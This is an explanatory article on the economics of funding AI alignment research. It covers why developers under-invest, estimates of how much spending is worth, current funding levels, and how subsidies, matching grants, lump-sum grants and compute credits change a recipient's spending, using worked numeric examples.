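# How to pay for alignment research: subsidies, matching grants, lump-sum grants and compute credits compared

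## Why is too little alignment research done, and how large is the shortfall?

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. It covers training methods, tests for dangerous or deceptive behaviour, techniques for understanding what happens inside a model, and ways to keep control of a system that its operators cannot fully trust. The definition used by UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, also includes avoiding harmful side effects and keeping systems under human oversight. Capability research makes AI systems more powerful, whatever its effect on safety. The two overlap in practice, which complicates almost every attempt to fund one without the other.

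Four kinds of organisation do alignment research. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, employ their own alignment teams; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples. University groups study alignment alongside other computer science. Non-profits depend mostly on donors. One of them, FAR.AI, secured over $30 million in commitments in 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Government institutes do research and pay others to do it. UK AISI, for instance, leads an international programme called the Alignment Project. Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, reports that four Canadian research projects joined it in February 2026.

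Far more people benefit from alignment research than pay for it. They include customers of the developer that did the research, customers of its rivals, and anyone whom a badly behaved system might harm. If the most serious warnings about advanced AI are right, they include everybody. Governments and philanthropists can fund some of the missing research through price subsidies, matching grants, lump-sum grants or compute credits. Which of these works best depends partly on why the research is missing.

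### Benefits that go to other people

An external benefit is the part of a project's benefit that goes to people other than those who pay for it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is an example. People mark which of two answers from a language model they prefer. A second model learns to predict these preferences, and the developer trains the first model to give answers that the second model scores highly. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published the method in 2017, and anybody could read the paper and use the method. Trout (2025) notes in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that companies have since refined RLHF and its descendants extensively, and that these methods remain central to frontier systems. Rivals paid to refine the method but not to invent it, and the public paid nothing for chatbots that follow instructions better.

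Economists call something a public good when one person's use of it leaves no less for others and nobody can easily keep non-payers from using it. A training method meets both conditions once it is published, but only the first while its developer keeps it secret. Secrecy lets the developer keep more of the gain, but its rivals must then repeat the work or train their models without the method, which is worse for everyone else.

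Suppose an alignment project costs $1 million and would bring the developer $600,000 through better products and other people $2 million. The project is worth doing because it yields $2.6 million in all, but a developer that counts only its own gain will turn it down. This is under-provision, which means that people do less of something than they would if they counted everyone who benefits. A funder would need to add only $400,000 to get the project done. If the developer's own gain were $1.1 million, it would go ahead without help, and a grant would lead to no extra research.

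RLHF falls between these two cases. It makes a model safer in some respects and much more pleasant to use, so its inventors had a commercial reason to develop it. Companies have less commercial reason to research failures that have not happened yet.

### Three reasons why developers do too little

Too little alignment research is done for three reasons: knowledge spreads to others, some possible harms are larger than any developer could pay for, and developers that delay lose ground to competitors. Trout examines all three in an article on whether compulsory insurance would make frontier developers more careful. He recommends such a mandate and works for a company that insures AI risks, so he has an interest in finding problems that insurance could solve, though he says the company did not fund the research.

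The standard argument for public research grants is that knowledge spreads to firms that did not pay for it. AI safety research produces mostly ideas and algorithms, and economists consistently find that the benefits of such intangible assets spread to other firms more than those of machines and buildings do. Developers also have to pay for the research before anyone knows whether the idea works. Trout expects the shortfall to be in exploratory work on quite different ways of building safe systems, rather than in small improvements to established methods, which developers make readily. Many experts think those small improvements will not be enough as AI becomes more capable. Trout infers the shortfall from research in other fields and gives no measurement of how much of the value of alignment research goes to others instead of the developer that pays for it.

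Even if no knowledge leaked, companies would have too little reason to prevent harm they could not pay for. Liability law encourages a company to prevent accidents by making it pay for them, but it cannot pay more than it has, and its owners lose nothing further from damage above that amount. Lawyers call a company "judgment-proof" if it cannot pay for all the damage it causes. Trout asked which frontier developers could survive a sudden liability of $20 billion. Based on their finances in mid-2025, he thought the technology giants (Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta) plainly could, several start-ups probably could not, and OpenAI and Anthropic might manage by raising more capital. He had earlier treated the judgment-proof problem as the main distortion in the industry, but to his own surprise he now ranks it below competition.

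That ranking holds for losses of about $20 billion but looks weaker for the losses that worry alignment researchers most. US agencies value a life at around $10 million when they write safety rules, so an accident that killed a million people would do about $10 trillion of damage, far more than any frontier developer could pay. After an extinction, no one could sue at all.

Competition discourages alignment research that delays a release. A developer that spends three months on alignment before releasing a model gives its rivals three months to win its customers. Trout estimates that OpenAI spent over $5 billion on research and development in 2024, roughly 150 percent of its revenue. He argues that start-ups with losses this large fear falling behind more than they fear a rare disaster. Leaders of these companies also describe the rewards of winning as enormous, which makes coming second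 look even worse.

As evidence of neglect, he cites press reports of developers rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities, OpenAI's disbanding of its team for studying the control of superhuman systems, and a survey in which 70 percent of machine-learning researchers wanted more priority for safety research. None of this evidence is strong. The press reports concern particular releases, and researchers in most fields would probably ask for more research. Stronger evidence comes from how the survey answers changed when the examples of safety research included everyday problems such as biased decisions. The same share of respondents wanted more of it, but fewer wanted "much more", which suggests that they were thinking of catastrophic risks.

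Money helps with some of these problems more than others. A grant can cover the cost of research that others will copy, but it cannot easily make a company act as if it would bear a loss larger than its assets, and it does not give back the three months.

### What developers gain for themselves

Developers do a fair amount of alignment research without any help, for commercial reasons. For example, language models "hallucinate", or present invented claims as fact, and customers will not rely on a system for serious work if it does this often. A company that solved the problem would take business from all the others. Trout concludes from this that safety work is hard to separate from work on product quality, and that fierce competition should produce plenty of safety work on frequent accidents that annoy or harm customers. A subsidy for this kind of research would mostly pay developers for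 what they already do.

Reputation is a weaker motive because developers share it. Customers and voters often judge an industry as a whole, so a careless company can benefit from the good reputation that careful ones have built, and a bad accident at one company hurts them all. Trout examines American nuclear power at length. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, reactor owners realised that any one of them could ruin the rest. They set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and reports on them, and the industry's own mutual insurer sells cover only to the institute's members. Trout considers this unusually successful self-regulation, but it was backed by a federal regulator that could revoke licences, and it came only after the accident.

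Some AI companies already contribute to research they will not own. Anthropic and Amazon Web Services are among the backers of the Alignment Project, which UK AISI launched in July 2025 with over £15 million. The programme's funding is small compared with the $5 billion that Trout estimates one developer spent on research in 2024.

The amount of outside funding needed therefore varies widely between projects. Research that makes a product more reliable next quarter needs almost none. A funder may have to pay nearly the whole cost of research on rare catastrophes, because the developer gets little of the benefit and would escape most of the loss.

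### How much would be worth spending?

The external benefit of alignment research has no market price, so any estimate of the right amount has to start from the harm the research might prevent. In the best-known attempt, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones used the method US agencies use to decide how much a safety rule may cost.

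Jones starts from the value of a statistical life. If people will each pay $1,000 to avoid a one in 10,000 chance of death, then 10,000 of them will together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, so a statistical life is valued at $10 million. Jones then supposes that AI carries a 1 percent risk of killing everyone. Avoiding that risk is worth 1 percent of $10 million, or $100,000, to each person, which is more than a year of American output per person (about $85,000). Spread over the ten or twenty years in which the danger might arrive, it comes to roughly 5 to 10 percent of income a year.

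So far this is only what people would pay to remove the whole risk for certain. The next step brings in how well the money works. Let s be the share of income that goes to reducing the risk. At the best level of spending, in Jones's model,

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v

where η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent, δ is the risk itself, and v is the value of a person's remaining life divided by a year's consumption. With $10 million for a life and $56,000 for consumption, v is about 180. Jones takes 0.01 for η as a cautious guess and 1 percent for δ. The product is 1.8 percent, so on these numbers a country should spend a little under 2 percent of its GDP.

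Jones's full model replaces the guess for η with a curve along which each extra dollar removes less risk than the one before. In the baseline, the risk is 1 percent over ten years, half of it cannot be removed at any price, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of the rest. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years. That figure falls to 8.3 percent if the risk is half as large, and to 5.9 percent if only a fifth of the risk is removable. Jones gives no weight to people not yet born in these calculations. When he counts one future generation as large as the present one, the baseline figure rises to 29.5 percent.

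Nobody knows the true inputs, so Jones also ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with random inputs. The risk ranged from 0 to 2 percent, the removable share from 0 to 100 percent, and the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million. He also varied the effectiveness of spending and the length of the dangerous period. Across 10 million runs, the best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in 65.1 percent of the runs and zero in 33.1 percent.

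In nearly all runs of the model, the best amount to spend is either very large or zero. It is zero when the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it. With the other baseline numbers unchanged, the best amount falls to zero if spending is one-fifth as effective, or if the risk is 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent.

These percentages are also inconsistent with the value of life used to calculate them. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person. In the baseline, this lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The mismatch appears to come from the units. Jones sets income over the whole ten-year period equal to one but measures the value of a life in single years of consumption, so a life counts for about ten times too much. With both in the same unit, the first dollar of baseline spending would buy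 roughly 40 cents' worth of safety, so the best amount to spend would be zero. The simulations use the same set-up, so well over a third of them would also end at zero.

The value placed on life does not depend on any of this, so it allows a simpler test. At $10 million each, the lives of about 340 million Americans are worth $3.4 quadrillion. A billion dollars of research therefore pays for itself if it lowers the chance of extinction by one in 3.4 million. Jones's baseline curve implies that the first billion lowers it by about one in 8 million, which is not enough. But the curve rests on a guess about what an entire year's GDP would achieve, and the first few hundred capable people in a young field probably achieve much more per dollar than the curve implies. The first billion would be justified if it were two and a half times as effective as the baseline. That is a small improvement to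 require, although nobody has shown that the research achieves it.

Growiec and Prettner (2026) used a different method in *The Economics of p(doom)*, first circulated in 2025, and reached even larger numbers. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction.) They imagine a planner acting for all of humanity who faces an AI that can do every job and, if all goes well, makes the economy grow by 30 percent a year. They ask what share of consumption the planner would give up every year, forever, to be certain of the good outcome. To remove a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction, the planner would give up 87.5 percent. To remove a 1 percent chance of immediate extinction and a further 1 percent chance of extinction fifty years later, the planner would still give up at least 10 percent. These figures are for the case where people are only mildly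 averse to risk. With the degree of risk aversion that Growiec and Prettner consider realistic, the planner would give up almost all consumption.

The sacrifice is smaller than it sounds, because most of what the planner gives up is wealth that does not exist yet. Giving up 87.5 percent of consumption leaves an eighth of it, which at 30 percent growth returns to today's level in about seven years. A society with ordinary growth could not recover so quickly. The paper concludes that underinvestment in alignment research is "colossal", but its calculation values the complete removal of a risk, which no one is offering.

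The main objection to both papers is that they start from the value of reducing the risk and assume that spending can reduce it. Jones at least treats effectiveness as a variable, and his results range from zero to a large share of GDP depending on its value. Growiec and Prettner leave it out of their price. In slides for a meeting of economists in July 2025, Jones listed the evidence on the effectiveness of mitigation spending among his open questions, along with how much the world now spends and whether a tax on AI chips should pay for safety research. Without that evidence, both papers can show that success would be worth a great deal, which is a reason to look hard for good projects, but they can't show how many good projects there are.

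### How much goes to it now?

The most current count, from Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), covers only philanthropy, and its figures are often best guesses from public information. The amounts for 2025 add up to roughly $550 million, and more than three times as much is expected for 2026. Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, accounts for $400 million of the 2025 total, so one organisation decides where most of the money goes.

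The total includes AI safety work other than alignment research, such as policy work, training programmes and efforts to prevent misuse. It also counts some money twice when one funder gives to another, but it leaves out any grants that Coefficient Giving has not made public.

The philanthropic total leaves out government money. The Alignment Project has grown to £27 million and made its first 60 awards, according to UK AISI, and other countries also run programmes. In *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, one researcher's dataset on the field, government funding overtakes philanthropy around 2023. If that is right, the true total could be at least twice the philanthropic one, though authors define the field differently.

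The largest gap in the data is probably developers' own spending on alignment research. No reliable public total seems to exist, and one would be hard to calculate even with access to the companies' accounts. An engineer who reduces hallucinations is both doing alignment research and improving a product, so a company could honestly record the salary under either heading.

American GDP is around $29 trillion, so the $550 million in donations is about 0.002 percent of it. One percent would be $290 billion, more than 500 times as much. If governments and developers together brought the true total to ten times the philanthropic figure, it would still be only about a fiftieth of $290 billion. The comparison is loose because Jones's 1 percent would pay for anything that reduces the risk, not just alignment research, and because the donations come from and go to many countries. Coefficient Giving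 makes a more modest comparison, with climate philanthropy. Philanthropists gave $9 billion to $15 billion to limit climate change in 2023, about 20 times what it estimates they gave to AI safety in 2024. Coefficient Giving advises donors on AI safety and would like them to give more, and the ratio doesn't show how much either cause deserves.

The case that too little alignment research is done is much stronger than any estimate of the shortfall's size. Developers capture only part of the research's value, would bear only part of the harm from a catastrophe, and fall behind competitors when they slow down. For all these reasons, they spend less on it than would be best for everyone. Whether the right amount is twice current spending or a hundred times depends on what the next billion dollars would buy, which depends partly on how funders distribute the money.

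### Four ways to pay for more

A price subsidy pays a fixed share of research spending, sometimes through a tax credit. A matching grant adds a set amount for each dollar that the recipient or another donor puts in. A match rate of 1, or one dollar per dollar, is equivalent to a 50 percent price subsidy. A lump-sum grant does not vary with what the recipient or others spend. Most research grants work this way, including awards like those of up to $165,000 a year that Brooks describes for the Canadian projects. Compute credits give the recipient free or discounted computing time or model access instead of money.

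## What does each form of funding change in a research group's decision?

A research group that receives money for alignment research can do more of that research or move some of its own money to other things. Its choice depends on whether the funding makes further alignment research cheaper or only makes the group richer. Economists developed this distinction by studying grants from national governments to states and cities, but the same arithmetic applies to an AI company or a university laboratory.

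### One budget and several offers

Take a company with $100 million a year to divide between alignment research (s) and all its other work (c), such as building products and making its models more powerful. Suppose it values each combination according to the formula

U = 0.1 ln s + 0.9 ln c

where ln is the natural logarithm. The logarithms mean that each extra million spent on one kind of work is worth a little less to the company than the million before. The company does best when the last dollar is worth the same in either use, which happens when 0.1/s = 0.9/c. It therefore spends $10 million on alignment research and $90 million on everything else. With these preferences it would put a tenth of any budget into alignment research.

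An unrestricted grant of $10 million raises the company's budget to $110 million. The company spends a tenth of that, $11 million, on alignment research, which is $1 million more than it would have spent without the grant. The remaining $9 million goes to other work. Additionality, the extra research per dollar the funder spends, is 0.1.

Earmarking the grant, which means requiring the company to spend it on alignment research, does not change the $11 million total. The company would pass an audit because it spends the whole grant on alignment, but it adds only $1 million of its own and moves the $9 million it no longer needs for alignment to other work. Economists call money that can be moved this way fungible. Oates (1982) gives a household example in *The New Federalism*. If someone gave him $100 a month for food, he could buy the same food as before and spend $100 of his own income on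 whatever he liked.

An earmark changes what the company does if the grant is large enough. With a grant of $20 million, the company would prefer to spend only $12 million on alignment research, but it cannot spend less than the grant. It withdraws all $10 million of its own money, so alignment spending rises from $10 million to $20 million, and half the grant in effect still pays for other work. The earmark starts to matter when the grant exceeds about $11.1 million, the total the company would then choose to spend on alignment research. Oates thought such cases must be the exception among states and cities. They are probably more common in alignment research, because many universities and companies would spend little or nothing on it themselves.

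A matching grant lowers the price of alignment research for the company. At a match rate of 1, the company gets two dollars of alignment research for each dollar it gives up elsewhere. With the preferences above, it still spends $10 million of its own money and the funder adds $10 million, which doubles alignment research to $20 million. This costs the funder the same as the unrestricted grant but buys ten times as much extra research.

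A cap can remove this advantage. Suppose the funder matches dollar for dollar, up to $5 million. Once the company has put in $5 million and received $5 million, it has funded the $10 million of alignment research it was doing anyway, and it pays the full cost of any further research. The match has only made the company $5 million richer, so it spends a tenth of $105 million, or $10.5 million, on alignment research.

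The funder could instead pay only for new research. If it covers half of alignment spending above the original $10 million, the company raises the total to $19 million, with the company paying $14.5 million and the funder $4.5 million. Of these offers, only this one leads the company to move money from its other work to alignment.

Compute credits worth $10 million that the company can use only for alignment research act like the earmarked grant of $10 million, provided that the company would have bought that much computing for alignment anyway. It uses the credits and spends the money it saved on something else. (Recipients may also value credits at less than their list price.)

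| Offer | Funder pays ($m) | Alignment research ($m) | Other work ($m) | Extra alignment research per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10 | 90 | – |
| Unrestricted grant of 10 | 10 | 11 | 99 | 0.1 |
| Earmarked grant of 10 | 10 | 11 | 99 | 0.1 |
| Alignment-only credits of 10 | 10 | 11 | 99 | 0.1 |
| Earmarked grant of 20 | 20 | 20 | 100 | 0.5 |
| 1:1 match, no cap | 10 | 20 | 90 | 1 |
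| 1:1 match, capped at 5 | 5 | 10.5 | 94.5 | 0.1 |
| 50% subsidy above 10 | 4.5 | 19 | 85.5 | 2 |

The column for other work matters as much as the one for alignment if some of that work is capability research. A funder that gives this company an unrestricted $10 million mostly pays for work it did not intend to support.

### Keeping the recipient's own money in place

Funders can try to stop recipients from replacing their own spending with grant money. American grant programmes often include a "maintenance of effort" condition, which forbids the recipient to cut its own spending below some earlier level. If the company in the example accepts an earmarked $10 million on condition that it keeps spending $10 million of its own, alignment research reaches $20 million, the same total as with the uncapped match and at the same cost.

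A company with a matching grant contributes its $10 million because that is now the best use of the money. But under a maintenance condition, the company would still rather spend $11 million in total, so the funder has to check its accounts every year and be able to recognise alignment research. Smart and Bird (2009), in *Earmarked grants and accountability in government*, doubt that such rules usually do much to keep money for its intended purpose.

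Floors also go out of date. *Intergovernmental Grants and Policy Competition* (Clemens and Veuger, 2023) describes the main American welfare grant, whose maintenance requirement is based on what states spent in 1994. AI companies grow much faster than welfare budgets. If the company's budget doubled to $200 million, it would spend $20 million on alignment research without any help. The company could then keep its promise under an earmarked $10 million grant with a $10 million floor while raising its total alignment spending to only $21 million.

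Governments that receive grants have often redirected less of their own money than the theory predicts. Early studies reviewed by Clemens and Veuger found that a dollar of unrestricted aid raised local spending by 60 cents to a full dollar, far more than residents would have chosen to spend out of an extra dollar of income. Economists call this the flypaper effect, because money sticks where it lands. Later results are mixed. One study found that states withdrew almost as much of their own money as they received in federal highway aid. Another found that a dollar of federal aid to school districts at first raised their revenues by a dollar, but that local revenues fell to offset it within three years. If research groups behave like those school districts, a funder that judges a grant by its first annual report will overestimate its effect.

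### Caps, baselines and relabelling

An uncapped match commits the funder to an unknown sum, so most funders will want a cap. How much the cap weakens the match depends on its size. In the example, a $10 million cap changes nothing, because the company contributes $10 million even without a cap. With an $8 million cap, the company contributes $8 million, receives $8 million and stops there, for a total of $16 million of alignment research. If the cap is below about $5.3 million, the company spends more of its own money after the matching ends, and the match has the same effect as a gift. Smart and Bird give the conventional view that capped matches work like plain income. That is accurate for the $5 million cap but understates the effect of the $8 million one.

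Some evidence suggests that governments respond to caps in the expected direction. *Fiscal Federalism in the Twenty-First Century* (Agrawal, Brueckner and Brülhart, 2024) cites a study of Canada, where the federal government capped its matching grants to some provinces but not others. The provinces with caps lowered their spending on the affected programmes relative to the other provinces.

A funder can also control its costs by choosing what to match. In 2017 a bill in the US Congress would have replaced the open-ended federal match for Medicaid, the health programme for people with low incomes, with a capped amount per person enrolled. As Clemens and Veuger point out, states would still have gained by enrolling more people but would have lost the incentive to spend more on each one. An alignment funder could similarly pay a fixed sum for each additional researcher a group hires, which would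 encourage hiring but not higher salaries.

Paying only above a baseline looks like the best bargain in the table, but the funder has to know what the company would have spent anyway. Suppose the company persuades the funder that it would have spent only $5 million on alignment research, instead of $10 million. Paying half of everything above $5 million costs the funder $7.25 million instead of $4.5 million, but research rises only slightly, to $19.5 million. Each dollar from the funder then buys $1.31 of extra research. Setting the baseline too high is worse. If it is above about $13.4 million, the company would ignore the offer and stay at $10 million, because it would have to spend too much at full price before the subsidy started. Past spending is a natural guide, but a new group has none, and a group that expects this year's spending to become next year's baseline has a reason to spend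 less this year.

Any funding that depends on the recipient's spending also rewards relabelling other work as alignment research. If the company with the uncapped 1:1 match could relabel $10 million of other work, the funder's bill would rise from $10 million to $21 million. Real alignment research would rise only from $20 million to $22 million, because the $10 million match on the relabelled work is ordinary income to the company.

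American states did something like this in a federal programme that matched their payments to hospitals serving poor people. Clemens and Veuger describe a county nursing facility in Michigan that received $277 million and wired $271 million back to the state the same day. Federal auditors could trace that money through bank accounts, but bank records would not help them separate alignment research from product development.

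### Groups that do only alignment research

A non-profit that spends its entire $10 million budget on alignment research has no other work to move money to. A $10 million grant therefore raises its alignment spending to $20 million, whether or not the grant is earmarked. An uncapped 1:1 match has the same effect and also costs the funder $10 million. A match capped at $5 million raises the total to $15 million. In each case, every dollar from the funder adds a dollar of research.

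The subsidy above a baseline is very effective for the company but does nothing for the non-profit. The non-profit has already used its whole budget to reach the $10 million baseline, so it would have to raise more money before it could buy any research at half price. A match might help it raise that money if other donors respond, just as a grant might lead them to give less. But if its income is fixed, the non-profit gains nothing from a match that a simpler grant would not provide.

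Many groups fall between the company and the non-profit. A university laboratory might divide $10 million equally between alignment and other computer science. If it has the same kind of preferences as the company, but with equal weights, a grant of $5 million raises its alignment research from $5 million to $7.5 million, whether or not the funder earmarks the grant for alignment. A 1:1 match costs the funder the same $5 million and raises alignment research to $10 million.

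The additionality of an unrestricted grant is the share of an extra dollar that the recipient would put into alignment research, which is 10 cents for the company, 50 cents for the laboratory and the whole dollar for the non-profit. A funder choosing between a grant and a match should therefore find out what the recipient would do with more money. The recipient's current budget is not always a good guide, because a laboratory that already employs every alignment researcher it wants may spend the next dollar on something else.

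### How large should a subsidy be?

Nothing so far shows that a match rate of 1 is the right one. The British economist Arthur Pigou supplied a principle for choosing the rate in *The Economics of Welfare*, first published in 1920. He compared what an investment yields to the investor with what it yields to society. His examples of a difference between the two include lighthouses, lamps at private doors that also light the street, and scientific research, which he considered the most important. He proposed closing the gap with a "bounty", or subsidy.

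The size of the subsidy follows from what the recipient leaves out. Let b be the benefit to the recipient of the last dollar's worth of research, and e the benefit to everyone else. The best amount of research, counting everybody, is the amount at which the last dollar's worth brings exactly a dollar of benefit, so that b + e = 1. The recipient stops when its own benefit has fallen to the price it pays. If a subsidy covers a share σ of the cost, that price is 1 − σ. For the recipient to stop in the right place, 1 − σ must equal b, which gives

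σ = e / (b + e)

The corrective subsidy rate is thus the external benefit divided by the total benefit. With a match rate of m, the recipient pays 1/(1 + m) of each dollar of research, and the same reasoning gives

m = e / b

The corrective match rate is the external benefit divided by the private benefit. Agrawal and colleagues convert a subsidy rate σ to the equivalent match rate m using m = σ/(1 − σ). A recipient that captures half the benefit should receive a 50 percent subsidy or a 1:1 match, and one that captures 20 percent should receive an 80 percent subsidy or a 4:1 match. With a 4:1 match, the company in the example would keep its own spending at $10 million and the funder would add $40 million.

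The formula can produce a larger subsidy than a particular project needs. In the earlier example of a $1 million project worth $600,000 to a developer and $2 million to other people, a grant of $400,000 was just enough. The corrective rate for that project is 77 percent, or about $770,000. A funder that knows the developer's figures can save the difference, but a funder can offer the 77 percent rate to every developer without knowing the figures for each project. If developers capture the same share of the benefit from every project, they will go ahead with exactly those projects whose total benefit exceeds their cost.

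The formula also refers to benefits at the best level of research, so using today's benefits can give the wrong subsidy rate. Suppose each dollar of research brings 80 cents of external benefit, however much the company does. At the present $10 million, the last dollar of alignment research is worth a full dollar to the company, so external benefits are 0.8/1.8, or 44 percent of the total. A 44 percent subsidy would raise research to $18 million. The best amount is $50 million, where the last dollar is worth 20 cents to the company, and reaching it takes an 80 percent subsidy.

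Nobody has good measurements of these shares. Smart and Bird say that reliable estimates of spillovers are scarce even for ordinary government services, and that governments often set match rates much higher than spillovers could justify. The uncertainty is worse for alignment research, and when the recipient captures little of the benefit, a small error in estimating its share changes the match rate a lot. Lowering the estimate from 20 percent to 10 percent raises the match from 4:1 to 9:1.

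If the group pays 1 percent, the match rate is 99:1. A group would need $100,000 to run a $10 million project, which is close to a plain grant with a token contribution. Offering such a match without a cap would also be reckless, because the company in the example could contribute its usual $10 million and the funder would owe $990 million. If the funder caps its own contribution at, say, $20 million, the match is more or less the same as the earmarked grant of $20 million.

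Agrawal and colleagues note that the calculated match rate for some public services is infinite, so the central government would have to take over the service. Pigou had already described full public funding as a more extreme form of bounty. His examples included town planning, police and advice to farmers about better methods, for which it would have been difficult to collect a fee. Research on rare catastrophes may belong in this group.

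### When does a subsidy bring in more than it costs?

The company in the example responds to a match by leaving its own spending unchanged, which is a consequence of the logarithms. Other recipients might contribute more or less than before. The relevant quantity is the price elasticity of research, the percentage by which research rises when its price to the recipient falls by 1 percent. If the elasticity ε is constant and the recipient does s₀ of research without help, a subsidy at rate σ raises research to

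s = s₀ (1 − σ)^(−ε)

The funder pays σs. Dividing the extra research, s − s₀, by this cost gives the additionality:

[1 − (1 − σ)^ε] / σ

This is greater than 1 only if (1 − σ)^ε is less than 1 − σ, which requires an elasticity above 1 because 1 − σ is a fraction. For example, when the price halves, a recipient with an elasticity of 1 does twice as much research while spending the same amount of its own money, so the funder pays for all the extra research. A recipient with a higher elasticity also spends more of its own money, while one with a lower elasticity spends less.

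With a 50 percent subsidy, each dollar from the funder buys 59 cents of extra research if the elasticity is 0.5, a dollar if it is 1, and $1.50 if it is 2. At an 80 percent subsidy, the figures for elasticities of 0.5 and 2 are 69 cents and $1.20. A higher rate brings both figures closer to a dollar because the funder then pays for most of the research, whatever the recipient does.

Elasticity is likely to be high when a recipient can easily switch between topics. A laboratory whose staff could study either the safety or the efficiency of language models might shift many of them for a modest subsidy. Elasticity will be low if the group has run out of good ideas or cannot hire. The measure applies to a subsidy on all research. When a funder pays only for research above a correctly measured baseline, at a subsidy rate of σ, each dollar buys 1/σ dollars of extra research whatever the elasticity,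 or $2 at a 50 percent rate. A recipient that barely responds then costs the funder little but also does little extra research.

A subsidy can be worthwhile even if its additionality is below 1. If each dollar of extra research brings $4 of benefits to other people, a subsidy with an additionality of 0.59 still yields about $2.34 of those benefits per dollar. The other 41 cents go to the recipient's other work, where they may do some good or speed up a race between developers.

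### Why lump sums suit other purposes

Pigou was thinking mainly about private businesses. Oates developed the theory for grants between governments, and his 1982 article applies it to President Reagan's plan to merge many narrow federal grants into broad ones that states could spend more freely. Oates argues that a central government should usually offer matching grants to encourage activities that benefit people elsewhere. His example is basic research. The government should give lump sums without conditions to help poorer places provide decent services, or to share out the revenue from better-designed taxes.

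The worked example shows why redistribution calls for a lump sum. The uncapped match costs the funder $10 million, but the company would be just as happy with an unrestricted $7.2 million, because it has to do more alignment research than it would choose to collect the match. The extra $2.8 million would be wasted if the funder only wanted to help the company, but if the funder wanted more alignment research for the sake of other people, it is the cost of getting the company to do the additional research.

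Redistribution between research groups makes sense when a group has the right priorities but too little money. Two non-profits may do equally useful alignment research when only one has a rich patron. A 1:1 match would give more to the group with the patron, while a lump sum can go to whichever group would achieve the most with another dollar. Neither group has other work to move money to, so the funder loses no additionality by giving a lump sum instead of a match. Oates's rule therefore supports matches for large companies with many uses for their money and lump-sum grants for specialist groups with little money, even though both do research that benefits everyone.

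Oates predicted that states and cities would spend less under Reagan's broad grants than under the narrow matching grants they replaced, because a lump sum does not lower the price of anything. Later studies support his argument about prices. Clemens and Veuger report that states spend substantially more per Medicaid patient when the federal government matches their spending at a higher rate, and that states had paid more generous welfare benefits when the federal share was larger. These findings show that recipients respond to matches, but not that the extra spending was worth its cost. Agrawal and colleagues know of no empirical study that measures how matching grants affect economic welfare or compares their effect with that of general-purpose grants.

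The comparison between states and research groups also has limits. A state can pass a grant on to its residents by cutting taxes, but a non-profit has no taxpayers. On the other hand, alignment funders cannot always distinguish the work they want from other work, whereas the federal government can tell whether a state has built a hospital or a motorway.

### Expensive money and hidden costs

The corrective formulas assume that a dollar from the funder costs society exactly a dollar. But governments raise money through taxes, which discourage work and investment and encourage avoidance. *The Optimal Taxation Approach to Intergovernmental Grants* (Dahlby, 2009) accounts for this damage with the marginal cost of public funds, which is the loss to the private sector when a government raises one more dollar. For example, if a tax rate is 25 percent and each further percentage point shrinks the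 taxed activity by 1 percent, the paper's formula gives a cost of about $1.33 for another dollar of revenue.

In Dahlby's model, governments should sometimes offer higher subsidies when taxes do more damage. The recipients in his model are also governments, so a subsidy mostly changes which taxpayers bear the cost. In one example, outsiders receive 20 percent of the direct benefits of a local project, which would ordinarily justify a subsidy of 20 percent. The project also increases tax revenue, and a third of the increase goes to other places. Extra revenue is more valuable when taxes do more damage, so the best subsidy rises to 25.6 percent if a dollar of revenue costs $1.50, and to 26.5 percent if it costs $2. It rises to 34.7 percent if raising a dollar costs the central government $1.20 and local governments $1.80.

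A private developer does not fund research from taxes. If its dollar costs society a dollar and the government's costs $1.33, Dahlby's condition implies dividing the match rate by 1.33, so a 4:1 match becomes 3:1 and an 80 percent subsidy becomes 75 percent. This correction is small compared with the uncertainty about how much of the benefit the developer captures. The extra cost of public money is a stronger argument against paying for research that would have happened anyway than for lowering the match rate. In the example, half the cost of the uncapped match, $5 million, pays for part of the $10 million of research the company would have done without it. Philanthropists raise no taxes, but money they spend on research that would have happened anyway is also unavailable for other projects.

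Alm (1983) also found, in *The Optimal Structure of Intergovernmental Grants*, that the best match rate depends on tax distortions and on how much each government cares about redistribution, as well as on spillovers. In his numerical model, conditional lump sums were worse than other grants. This is consistent with the table above, where earmarking either has no effect or lets the recipient withdraw all its own money.

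That ranking can change when the funder does not know what the research costs. Huber and Runkel (2006), in *Optimal Design of Intergovernmental Grants Under Asymmetric Information*, model a central government that wants to redistribute between high-cost and low-cost local governments but cannot tell which are which. They show that earmarked lump sums and capped matches, unlike unrestricted grants and uncapped matches, can achieve the best result possible without that knowledge.

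If a funder gives larger unrestricted grants to groups with expensive projects, every group has a reason to say its project is expensive. An uncapped matching grant has a similar weakness, because the group that spends the most receives the most, whether its costs are high or it is careless with money. Requiring groups to spend a set amount on the research makes exaggeration less attractive, because a group with low costs would have to spend more on the project than it wanted to.

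Smart and Bird add that sharing actual costs can be a reasonable second-best option when a funder cannot measure need directly. A laboratory often does not know how much computing an alignment experiment will take until the experiment is partly done, and the funder knows even less. The funder could agree to pay 80 percent of the computing bill up to a fixed limit. The laboratory would then have some reason to economise, and the funder would not have to guess the bill in advance.

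## Do subsidies and tax credits produce more research, and is it the right research?

American companies get far more federal support for research through the research tax credit and deduction than through direct funding programmes, as Coughter notes. Governments have offered tax credits for research in general for decades, and most of the evidence on how companies respond to research subsidies comes from these credits.

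### How a research tax credit works

A tax credit reduces a company's tax bill by a share of its research spending. If the company spends $40 million on qualifying research and the rate is 25 percent, it pays $10 million less in tax. A deduction of the same size is worth much less because it only reduces the company's taxable profit. At the American federal rate of 21 percent, an extra deduction of $10 million saves $2.1 million.

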